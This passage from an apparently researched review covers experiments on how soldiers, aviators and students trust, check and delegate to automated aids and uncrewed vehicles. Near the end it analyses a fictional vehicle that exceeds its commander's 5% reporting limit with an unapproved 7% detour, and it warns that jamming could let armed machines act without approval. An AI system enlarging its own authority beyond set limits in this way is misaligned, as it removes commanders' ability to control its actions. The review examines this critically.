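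This calculation uses the stated reliabilities, which the aircrew may not have believed. The operational group had real experience of close air support, in which they would have worked with controllers. They might reasonably have doubted that a single number could capture what a trained soldier at the scene knows, or that an imaginary drone would be as reliable as stated. The experiment gave them no feedback that might have changed their minds.

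Unlike the Fort Sill students, the French aircrew never had to choose between a machine and themselves, so their preference for the controller can't come from overconfidence or a wish to do the job personally. It is evidence that some people trust a machine less than another person with the same stated record. Marchand and colleagues also review studies in which advisers' expertise varied. When the human and the machine both appeared to be experts, people tended to trust the human more, perhaps because they expect more of a human expert.

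Experience with the advisers can also change which one people favour. In the X-ray study by Merritt and colleagues, participants favoured the machine at first but later came to favour the human. The French experiment measured only first impressions, because its participants had no way to learn which source was better.

### Convoys, risk and workload

Three studies using the same simulation, Convoy Leader, seem to have conflicting findings about when people prefer a human adviser. Participants have to find the safest route for a convoy through a hostile city. A map of earlier bomb attacks and enemy areas implicitly favours one route, while a human adviser recommends another.

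Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, gave 40 participants three scenarios in which the danger of attack was low, moderate or high. Participants followed the human's advice less when the danger was high, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each.

Pearson, Welk and colleagues seemed to find the reverse in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*. Each of their 126 students chose one route after seeing the map and a 30-second video of an intelligence officer. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, and those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. *In Automation We Trust?* by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) reports similar results, but it analyses the same students, so it is not a replication.

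The two studies' findings on risk are mostly compatible because each found its effect in a different measure. Lyons and Stokes found that danger changed which route people took but not their stated intentions. Pearson and colleagues found that perceived danger was associated with the trust students reported in questionnaires but not with the routes they chose, which showed no significant preference for either source.

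The studies also dealt with risk differently. Lyons and Stokes made the scenario more dangerous, while Pearson and colleagues kept the scenario the same and asked people afterwards how risky it had seemed. A student who believed the officer's warning about the other route would probably have considered the city more dangerous. In that case, trust in the officer would have raised the perceived risk, rather than the reverse.

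The results of Lyons and Stokes may have another explanation. The map shows where attacks have happened, so in a more dangerous scenario it may have given people better reasons to avoid the officer's route. They would then have been responding to evidence without feeling any differently about automation. Pearson and colleagues also question whether the human adviser's recommendations were consistent across scenarios.

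The finding on workload is weaker. The workload questionnaire had low internal consistency (.49, where researchers usually look for at least .7), so its items were probably not all measuring the same thing. The result also seems to contradict a 2004 study in which people relied more on automation when their workload was higher, though busy people may well rely on a machine they don't trust. The map was an unusual kind of automation because people had to work out its recommendation themselves. Someone short of time might have found it easier to listen to the officer, and Pearson and colleagues suggest something similar.

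Marchand and colleagues explain the conflict by age and experience, since older and more experienced people would trust automation more under their hypothesis. The participants in Lyons and Stokes all came from an air base, 40% of them were military, and their average age was 36, while the students in Pearson and colleagues were 19 on average. But when Marchand and colleagues tested the hypothesis on their own aircrew, the results went against it.

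A third convoy study is also evidence against it. *Leading the Convoy* compared the 126 students with 29 members of special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers were significantly more likely than the students to take a third route, which neither the map nor the officer had recommended, and they reported less risk and a lower workload. The research group's papers label some of these averages inconsistently, but the students' figures for risk and workload fit the regression results in the earlier papers, so the comparison is probably sound.

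All three groups were in their late thirties, but the air base personnel relied less on the human adviser when the danger was high, the French aircrew preferred the human, and the special operations soldiers more often made their own choice. Years of service alone can't explain these differences, and the kind of experience people have may matter more. Aircrew who have worked with ground controllers know what a good one can do, and soldiers who have planned movements through hostile territory have grounds for their own opinion about a route.

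The choices also differed. The convoy task had a third route, so a soldier who distrusted both advisers could reject both. The French aircrew had to pick one of two images and had no information of their own, so their preference for the controller doesn't show that they would have put his judgement above theirs.

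## Army aviators choosing when to switch automation on

Pilots often have more choice than the French aircrew did. They can do a task themselves, hand it to a machine and take it back a minute later. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study of this kind of choice at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, each completed four trials of a computer simulation. Each trial lasted about five minutes and involved four simultaneous tasks.

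The aviators could switch automation on or off for any task at any time. When an aviator's performance on a task fell below a threshold, the program also displayed a suggestion to automate that task. The researchers could therefore compare when aviators handed over tasks on their own with when they did so after a prompt.

The automation was about 70% accurate in two of the trials and about 90% accurate in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed a 12-item questionnaire about their trust in the automation they had just used. They also rated their workload several times during each trial. The software logged when they switched automation on, whether a prompt had come first and how long the automation stayed on.

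### Which tasks the aviators delegated

The table shows how often the aviators delegated each task without a prompt. Seventeen aviators had four trials each, for a total of 68 trials, so each figure is probably the number of trials in which an aviator delegated the task at least once.

| Task | What the aviator does | Delegated without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | Switches pumps to keep two draining fuel tanks near a target level | 59 of 68 (87%) |
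| Tracking | Uses a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a target | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | Listens for her call sign and sets the radio as instructed | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| System monitoring | Presses a button when a light comes on | 24 of 68 (35%) |

The aviators mostly delegated the two tasks that need continuous control. The other two need only occasional responses. For example, putting out a light takes one button press, so handing over the lights saves little work, although the aviator no longer has to watch for them. Ranes and colleagues don't report how well the aviators did each task by hand, so it is unclear whether the aviators delegated the tasks on which the automation had the greatest advantage over them.

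Scores were 1.06 points higher on average when the automation was on for an extra 10% of the time. But the aviators didn't report a lower workload when they used it more, and the researchers suggest that they kept monitoring the tasks they had handed over. The aviators may also have switched the automation on when they were busiest. In that case, it could have made their work easier even though their workload ratings were no lower, because the ratings would have been even higher without it.

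### Who starts the handover

Aviators accepted prompts more often when their workload was high. They rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they didn't. Ranes and colleagues see accepting prompts as a practical way to cope when attention is short. Unlike delegation, accepting prompts did not clearly depend on the task.

However, the prompts appeared only when performance fell, which is more likely when aviators are overloaded. Overloaded aviators may therefore have accepted more prompts because they received more. The researchers don't report how many prompts appeared, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated.

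Delegation (coefficient .309) also predicted more use of the automation than prompted handover (.193). If these coefficients are shares of the trial, as the researchers' graphs suggest, delegating a task was associated with about 93 extra seconds of automation in a five-minute trial, and accepting a prompt with about 58. Ranes and colleagues conclude that people leave automation on longer when they have chosen it themselves.

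Timing could explain the difference just as well. An aviator can delegate a task in the first second of a trial, but a prompt comes only after her performance has fallen. If she accepts a prompt two minutes into the trial, the automation can run for at most three more minutes. The researchers measured the total time automation was on, not how long each handover lasted, so they can't tell whether aviators turned it on earlier or kept it on longer once it had started. The difference may also be due to chance. Given the standard errors (.041 and .052), and treating the two estimates as independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

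The prompts also differ from the advice in the Fort Sill experiments because they recommend that the machine take over a task, without judging anything about the outside world, such as whether a soldier is hiding in a photograph. An aviator whose fuel tanks are running low may already know she needs help, in which case the prompt only reminds her that help is available. Her response is weak evidence of whether she would believe the same machine if it reported a hostile aircraft.

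*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a companion study by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, compared two ways of switching tasks between aviator and automation. Twenty-four Army aviators performed the same four tasks in ten-minute blocks. In two blocks, the system suggested when to hand a task over or take it back, and the aviator decided. In the other two, the system took over tasks and returned them without the aviator's consent, based on a model's estimate of the aviator's workload.

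The aviators' questionnaire answers showed no clear difference in trust between the two arrangements, but their eye movements differed. While the automation managed the fuel, they spent an average of about 26% of their gaze time on that task when the system had imposed the handover and 13% when they had a choice. This was the only individual measure of trust that differed significantly. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as a sign of lower trust, but an aviator who may get the fuel task back without warning has good reason to watch it, however much she trusts the automation.

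The aviators also seemed to understand the situation better when they had a choice, scoring about .84 out of 1 on questions about it, compared with .64 when they had none. However, one question was about which tasks the machine had recently performed, and this is easier to answer for someone who switched the automation on herself. The aviators did slightly worse with a choice (.56 compared with .64) on questions about what was on the screen at that moment, such as which lights were lit.

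### Stated trust and actual use

Neither trust questionnaire in the first study predicted how long aviators used the automation, whether they delegated tasks or whether they accepted prompts. Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust automation reported more trust in this system after using it, but they didn't use it more. Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap" and warn against relying on questionnaires alone.

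The warning is sensible, but the study is too small to show that trust doesn't matter. Each aviator had one score for general trust, and a study of 17 people is likely to detect a correlation only if it is above about .6. Use varied greatly between tasks, but the questionnaire after each trial covered the automation as a whole, so it couldn't record whether an aviator trusted the machine with the fuel but not with the radio. The researchers also didn't ask how confident the aviators were in their own performance, so they couldn't test whether trust minus self-confidence predicted use better.

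The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% accurate. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. This could have been reasonable, because someone doing four tasks at once may well score below 70% by hand.

Alternatively, the aviators may not have noticed the difference between 70% and 90% accuracy. Over ten lights, a machine that is 70% accurate has a 15% chance of making no more than one mistake, and a machine that is 90% accurate has a 26% chance of making at least two. The two settings would therefore often look alike, even to an aviator who gave the lights her full attention.

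Stated trust was much more closely related to use in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), an Air Force experiment. Forty people, mostly Air Force officers in graduate school, each played a weapons director aboard a radar aircraft and sent other aircraft to intercept an enemy. Software recommended what each aircraft should do and carried out the recommendations the participant accepted, so it worked in approval mode. Participants could also direct the aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks each time.

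Before the main scenario, half of the participants read that an enemy attack on the system had made its recommendations about 15% less reliable, though the software was the same for everyone. Half of each group also had a higher task load, with about two and a half times as many aircraft and other forces to deal with.

| Briefing | Task load | Stated trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
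|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning | High | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning reduced both trust and use. But among people who received the warning, those with a high load accepted many more recommendations than those with a low load, even though their trust in the software was no higher.

Across all 40 participants, the correlation between trust and use was .68. Much of this comes from the warning, which lowered both. Among people who had the same briefing and the same load, the correlation, calculated from the individual results in Daly's thesis, is about .45 overall, .64 for people with a low load and .08 for people with a high one. The difference between the two loads could be due to chance (p is about .06), but it could help explain why trust didn't predict use among aviators with four tasks to do at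 once. A busy person, such as someone delegating to several vehicles, may use automation she doubts because some of the work would otherwise go undone.

Even the correlation at low load may overstate how much trust affects use. Several of Daly's trust questions asked whether participants had been willing to accept the recommendations. Someone who had just accepted most of them would naturally answer yes, whether or not she trusted the software.

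Daly worries that overloaded people will keep using unreliable automation and act on its errors. This is a danger if an enemy has badly corrupted the software. But the briefing described only a 15% loss of reliability, and a person who can't direct every aircraft by hand may do better with slightly worse recommendations than with none.

### Aids that do more of the work

The aviators decided when to use automation, but the researchers didn't vary how much of a task it performed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) varied this in an experiment with 56 engineering students in Berlin, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure stable during the repair.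 They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal.

One group of 14 students did everything by hand. Three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. All three aids gave a diagnosis. The first left the rest to the student, the second also listed what to do, and the third worked in approval mode and could carry out the whole procedure.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three groups had their aids in the middle three. The researchers told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed an additional one at the end of the fourth block.

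| What the aid did | Average time to order the right repair | Average time with oxygen out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and listed the actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and acted on approval | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

With any of the aids, students identified almost 100% of the faults that the aid had diagnosed correctly, compared with about 91% for the group without an aid. The aid in approval mode helped most. It kept the oxygen under better control, as expected, because it did that work itself. But students also approved its diagnosis about seven seconds sooner, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis.

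This is partly because they checked less when checking was hard. For the simplest faults, students could confirm the diagnosis by looking at two readings, and all three groups nearly always did. For the most complex faults, they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. Students with the aid in approval mode were more likely to skip this step. They never had to make such adjustments after approving a repair, and seem to have stopped making them beforehand too.

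Approval mode may encourage haste because the machine starts work as soon as the person agrees. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) with a similar simulation, which Manzey and colleagues review, the most automated aid worked in veto mode and waited a fixed time before acting. People with this aid spent more time checking than people who had to do the repairs themselves. They gained nothing by hurrying and had no other repair work to do while they waited. Changing when the machine acts, without changing how much it does, might therefore get people to check more.

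Students' workload also fell most with the aid in approval mode, whereas the aviators' workload didn't fall when they used automation more. One possible reason is that the aviators chose when to use automation and may have done so when they felt busiest, while Manzey and colleagues assigned the aids to students at random. The students' aids were also right about every fault but one, while the aviators' automation often performed imperfectly and may have needed more supervision.

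### When the aid is wrong

Of the 42 students in the three groups with aids, 18 followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

The results don't show that more automated aids mislead people more. The group with the most automated aid made the fewest mistakes, but with 14 students in each group, a true difference of 30 percentage points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose experiment with pilots Manzey and colleagues also review, did find such an effect. One aid indicated where ice had formed on the aircraft, and another also recommended what to do about it. When the aids were wrong, pilots performed worse than they did without an aid, especially if the aid also recommended an action.

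The students still benefited from their aids overall. Across all 19 faults, 18 of which the aid diagnosed correctly, students got about 18.6 right with an aid and about 17.3 without one. At these rates, an aid would have to be wrong about one fault in five before people did better without it. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which would be unwise in a real spacecraft, but it shows that people can be better off with an aid even if they often fail to catch its errors.

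Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who noticed the error spent longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

A second experiment with 88 students investigated why. All of them used the aid in approval mode, and the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it, and six of these hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what the readings had shown. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the display had shown a much lower one. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

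Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis therefore either didn't open all the evidence or didn't take it in, rather than weighing it and deciding to trust the machine over it. Manzey and colleagues compare the failure to take in evidence to looking without seeing. This failure is a problem for anyone who measures reliance with computer logs, because a log can show that a person opened a reading but not that she thought about it.

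### After the first failure

Half of the students in the second experiment had seen the aid fail once at the beginning of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

In the longer sessions, an early failure sharply reduced students' stated trust, which recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for students who hadn't seen a failure. Stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour here too, but in this case people remained careful after they had begun to trust the machine again. Letting trainees see an aid fail may therefore protect them for longer than their questionnaire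 answers would suggest.

The last block of the first experiment also tested how students performed when their aid stopped working altogether. All the groups had become faster at identifying faults since the first block, even though the aids had been diagnosing for them. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves had also become better at keeping the oxygen in range, but those whose aid had done this for them had become slightly worse. They had apparently kept their diagnostic skills by checking the aid's diagnoses, but had missed two hours of practice at controlling the system.

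The loss was small, but Manzey and colleagues note that it could be greater after months or years of using automation. It is hard to tell from an experiment like this how much greater. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. A better test for an aviator who always delegates tracking would be to take the automation away occasionally and see how well she flies.

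## Supervising uncrewed vehicles

The Army aviators could see every task they had handed over and take it back at once. The operator of an uncrewed vehicle may be several kilometres away and knows only what she can learn from its sensors and messages. The radio link may fail, and a mistake may go on for minutes before she notices it. When she delegates a task to the vehicle, she relies on it to act sensibly while she isn't watching and to contact her when something needs her attention.

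### One mission from start to finish

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) works through a fictional mission in which an unconscious soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle to take the soldier to a field hospital.

The commander tells the vehicle aloud what it has to achieve and what matters most, and its software proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily spot the vehicle and might then fire on the rest of the unit. A second runs under trees, but debris often blocks it. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and might use up the vehicle's power.

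She chooses the route under the trees and sets conditions. The vehicle must put concealment before speed and report immediately if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify her and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the main points of the order back to her and sets off.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds only 2% to 3% to the journey, so it just informs her. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and going round it would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour when the vehicle is partway round and approves it, and the casualty reaches the surgeons.

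| Step | What the commander decides | What she relies on the vehicle to do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | What to achieve and what matters most | Interpret the order as she meant it |
| Choosing a route | Which proposal to accept | Estimate times and risks correctly, and not overlook a better route |
| Setting limits | How far it may depart from the plan, and when it must report | Recognise when it is about to pass a limit |
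| Travelling | Whether to step in | Drive safely, notice changes and report them accurately |
| Meeting an obstacle | Whether to approve a change or take over | Ask in time, and act sensibly if no answer comes |

When the operator chooses a route, she is taking advice. She delegates the other steps to the vehicle, and may have good reason to trust it with some but not others. For example, a vehicle that drives well may be bad at estimating whether the enemy can see it. It would then fail to report that it had passed the detection limit, and reading its messages more carefully wouldn't help her, because they would contain the same bad estimates.

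Offering a commander three routes instead of one is probably a weak safeguard against bad advice. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy. Software gave them a ranked list of all the options, the best three or only the best one. When its advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in all three cases. Accuracy did not fall when the software only listed the options with facts such as distances and left people to compare them. A commander might therefore do better to look at the terrain and the known enemy positions before seeing how the software rates each route.

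### Why an operator can't check everything

Supervising even one uncrewed vehicle may be too much for a commander who is also fighting a battle. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, modelling and simulation studies found that soldiers' main tasks, such as using the radio and guarding their surroundings, severely limit their ability to do so.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had participants supervise a drone and a ground vehicle in simulated missions of about five minutes. In each mission the drone detected 20 possible targets, and participants had six seconds to identify each one. The ground vehicle stopped seven times and waited for instructions. Participants also heard 20 radio calls and had five seconds to acknowledge those addressed to them. The workload averaged one event every 6.4 seconds,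 not counting questions about the situation and occasional movements of units on a map. Participants without help from automation noticed fewer than a quarter of these movements.

More vehicles make this worse because the operator has more requests to handle and they overlap more often. In an invented example, each vehicle needs 30 seconds of help every four minutes on average, and the requests come at random.

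| Vehicles | Share of her time spent on requests | Chance that another request comes while she handles one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 31% |
| 8 | 100% | 58% |

With eight vehicles, requests for help alone would fill the operator's time. Some vehicles would stand still until she got to them, and she could never look for mistakes that no vehicle had reported. She therefore has to rely on the vehicles to flag what needs her attention. Their designer, like the designer of a target-marking aid, has to choose how readily they do so. If the designer makes them ask for help less often to avoid swamping her, they will sometimes carry on when they should have stopped.

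### Who decides what the machine does

Automation can reduce the operator's workload, but the designer, the operator or the system itself has to decide which tasks to automate and when.

| Allocation | Who decides, and when | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The designer, before the mission | The operator always knows who is doing what | Help may come when she doesn't need it and be missing when she does |
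| Operator-controlled | The operator, during the mission | She can use what she knows about the situation | Deciding takes effort, often when she is busiest |
| System-controlled | Software, based on events, her performance or signals such as heart rate | She gets help without having to ask | The system may surprise her, and she may resent losing the choice |

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the choice between the last two as a trade-off between unpredictability and workload. They cite some good evidence that system-controlled allocation can reduce workload. In a study by Hilburn and colleagues, military air traffic controllers used software that advised them how aircraft should descend. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time.

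The two-vehicle experiment seems to provide further evidence. Its 16 participants, aged 18 to 28, each completed 12 missions. They did everything by hand in some missions, while in others software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through. This always happened under fixed allocation, but under system-controlled allocation it happened only if the participant had noticed too few of the first four movements on the map (the threshold was 50%). The table gives the results for the second half of the missions.

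| Allocation | Map movements noticed | Questions about the situation answered correctly | Workload (out of 100, whole mission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 22.6% | 29.7% | 42.5 |
| Fixed | 42.9% | 58.2% | 32.5 |
| System-controlled | 57.8% | 65.6% | 23.8 |

Automation clearly helped. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser also conclude that it helped more when the system controlled whether the automation was on, although the difference on the questions could be due to chance.

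This conclusion is hard to accept, because participants got almost the same help under both kinds of allocation. The software took over in 60 of the 64 missions with system-controlled allocation (four per participant), and it did so at the same point as under fixed allocation. The results were also the same without the participants for whom it had not taken over. So the gap of 15 percentage points can't come from giving help only to those who needed it, or from giving it at a better moment. The gap could be due to chance, though the workload ratings and the radio task showed the same advantage. Participants might also have tried harder if they could tell that the system was responding to their performance, but the experiment didn't test this.

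In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) investigated a related doubt, that any change in the level of automation might renew people's attention, whatever triggers it. The level changed with each participant's performance in one group and with time in the other. The groups performed about equally well, but the level changed more often in the first group, so they differed in more than the trigger. The researchers recommended a follow-up with pairs of participants. In that design, both participants normally get the same changes at the same times, but only one person's performance triggers them. It would also have settled the question about the two-vehicle experiment.

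Results look better in industry. *Teaming with Technology* reviews studies of system-controlled automation and finds that it reliably reduces workload. It also reports that trust is healthier when people can see why the system made a change and can quickly override it. Badly timed or confusing switching can erode trust, particularly if the person's performance triggers it.

A battlefield system would also have to react fast enough. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that measuring a person's performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, by which time the crisis may be over. They suggest several compromises. The operator could set the conditions for automation before the mission, as Army helicopter pilots could with an experimental aid called the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. The system could ask permission to take over a task, like the prompts the Army aviators received,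 or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects. These last two options apply approval mode and veto mode to task allocation. Only certain responses that protect the crew would need no permission.

### Delegating in large steps or small ones

An operator who allocates tasks herself needs a quick way to do it. A delegation interface lets her give a vehicle a whole mission in one command or specify the mission in detail, as a supervisor can with a capable subordinate.

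*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) describes a delegation interface designed for the US Army. The operator picks a template, such as reconnaissance or a search for roadside bombs, and fills in as much of the plan as she likes, and the software completes the rest. She can then watch a summary of how all the vehicles are doing or look into one vehicle's problem herself. The planned test scenario would have one person supervise two ground robots and a helicopter as they clear a route for a convoy.

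The best evidence on such interfaces comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants could send a robot from point to point by hand or call a "play", an automated behaviour named after the rehearsed moves of a sports team.

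In the first experiment, the delegation interface helped people win more often and faster when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although their workload rose slightly. The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Some fixed the level of detail, or whether participants commanded robots individually or in groups, while others let participants choose. Having the choice improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

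The extra workload in the second experiment suggests a reason. Choosing between a play and manual control takes time, and with eight robots people may not have had enough time to use the options well. A designer might therefore give an operator fewer options as the number of vehicles grows. Unfortunately, an operator with many vehicles probably needs the most help, and she also has the greatest need to adapt when one of them does something unexpected.

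Success at RoboFlag does not measure trust, since some people may have called plays only because they had no time to steer every robot. Overloaded participants in Daly's experiment similarly accepted recommendations from software they doubted.

### Explanations and handing over tasks

An operator might delegate more readily to automation that gives explanations. Lehman (2019) tested this in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, using a simulated intelligence and surveillance task that participants could hand over to automation. One group had more reliable automation than the other, and all participants worked with three different amounts of explanation.

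People trusted more reliable automation more, but they didn't hand the task over to it more often or sooner. Explanations affected neither trust nor handing over. Participants preferred to stay in control even when this made them run out of time, so at least some of them kept the task for a reason other than being able to do it better.

Lehman suggests that participants may have been too busy to use the explanations. If so, explanations will be least useful to the people who most need to delegate. However, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it gave them more information about itself. Letting them choose how much information to see brought no further improvement.

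Both findings can be true. An explanation can help a person judge whether a particular recommendation is right, for example by showing that the software has overlooked a river. It is much less useful for predicting how the machine will perform over the next hour, which she needs to know before handing over a task. And if she wants to stay in control, explaining the machine's reasoning does not address that wish.

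In a study of people supervising several robots, Bahodi and colleagues found that the difficulty of the work also influenced how willing people were to let the robots act by themselves. People who happily delegate to a vehicle in a quiet exercise may therefore treat it quite differently in a battle.

### Soldiers, pilots and armed machines

Few participants in these experiments were soldiers, and none had a real armed robot beside them. The US Army's programme on calibrated trust came closer to those conditions, because Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data on armed drones and four-legged robots from soldiers at six events.

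| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four types of drone and heard explanations of their failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in simulation |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Used new systems in mock battles over three weeks |
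| Engineering event | 23 | Trained and exercised with robots and AI planning software |
| Live firing | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or fired an armed robot |

The equipment often failed. At the live firing, 18 soldiers in three groups used drones, which worked better for some groups than for others, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The other six soldiers worked with an armed four-legged robot. Because it malfunctioned, only four of them could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice.

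Soldiers' distrust of these machines afterwards would have been well calibrated. But a drone breaking down is poor evidence of whether its targeting software works, and a soldier who has seen both the drone and the software in use may find it hard to judge them separately. Some of the data could show how well soldiers' trust follows what they see. During the mock battles, for instance, 11 members of one platoon filled in questionnaires about an armed drone before training, after training, and after missions with their platoon and their company. The paper gives no trust scores because the researchers were still analysing the data.

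The soldiers' answers to the new questionnaire fell into four groups. One was about whether the machine works and follows the mission plan, another about whether it is negligent or dangerous, and a third about how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected, possibly because the questions were confusing. Still, a soldier could reasonably consider a robot both effective and dangerous, and a single trust score would hide that.

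According to Hepworth and colleagues, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) found that American military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed machines than in one where a machine directed humans. This fits Lushenko's finding that service members' trust in AI depends partly on human oversight. It also complicates the idea that people accept machines as advisers but not as replacements, because the cadets preferred giving tasks to a machine over taking direction from one. However, a soldier can refuse advice more easily than an order.

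The problem is worse for fighter pilots. In concepts such as the US Air Force's Skyborg, a pilot commands drones while flying her own aircraft, perhaps under attack. The people in the two-vehicle experiment missed most of what happened on their map even though they did not have to fly anything. A pilot could hardly steer the drones herself, so software would have to fly them while she decided where to send their sensors and whether they may attack. The Army aviators also preferred to hand over tasks that need continuous control, which suggests that pilots might readily accept this division. But the aviators could monitor those tasks and take them back from their seats, whereas a pilot who loses contact with a drone cannot monitor or control it.

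### Commanding by intent

For situations like this, Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", in which armies would treat vehicles somewhat as they treat junior officers. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and intended result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The proposal would extend this to machines.

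Hepworth and colleagues are responding to the better-known demand for meaningful human control, which usually requires that a person can understand what a weapon is doing and step in. They object that constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed. They also argue that armies already assign responsibility through command, so a commander who delegates a mission to a machine remains accountable for it, just as if she had delegated it to a person.

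Mission command among people depends on mutual trust, and a machine can't trust anyone. Hepworth and colleagues accept this but think a commander's confidence in the machine, within set limits, may be enough. That seems reasonable, since a soldier who doesn't trust the commander might hesitate or disobey, and a vehicle has no motive to do either.

The limits are a more serious problem. The fictional vehicle took a 7% detour, although the commander wanted to hear about anything over 5%. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, since the vehicle served the mission's purpose when it couldn't reach her. It may have been, but she had given no instructions for a loss of contact, so the vehicle's software had to determine which parts of the order mattered most. The detour was already under way when she approved it, so she had little real choice. On the ten-level scale, the vehicle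 moved by itself from asking for approval to acting first and reporting afterwards.

If a vehicle gains authority when it loses contact, an enemy can increase that authority by jamming the radio. For a vehicle carrying a casualty, the worst result might be a longer journey on a riskier path, but an armed vehicle might carry out an attack that nobody had approved. Armed vehicles, at least, would be safer if their authority shrank when they lost contact.

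The commander could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what should happen. Devitt (2023), who introduced the term "meaningful human command", similarly proposed that people authorise well-defined actions for a range of situations in advance, as patients do when they write instructions for their future medical care. In the story, the commander might have said, "If you can't reach me, accept a delay of up to 10%, and otherwise hide and keep trying." She had good reason to think of this, because the vehicle had warned her that debris often blocks that route. But nobody can foresee everything, and an order that covers every case is no longer mission command.

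It is also uncertain how well machines can interpret a commander's intent. Bunker (2020) judged that four principles of mission command (shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative) applied only partly to machines. Hepworth and colleagues now say that all four apply, two of them with qualifications. They cite advances in AI and the events of their story, but the story can't support this because they decided how the vehicle would behave. They acknowledge that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only by testing what people know about the machine. Until someone can also test the machine's understanding, a commander who hears her order repeated back can tell that the vehicle has recorded it, but not whether the vehicle will apply it as she intended.

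### Pairing handlers with machines

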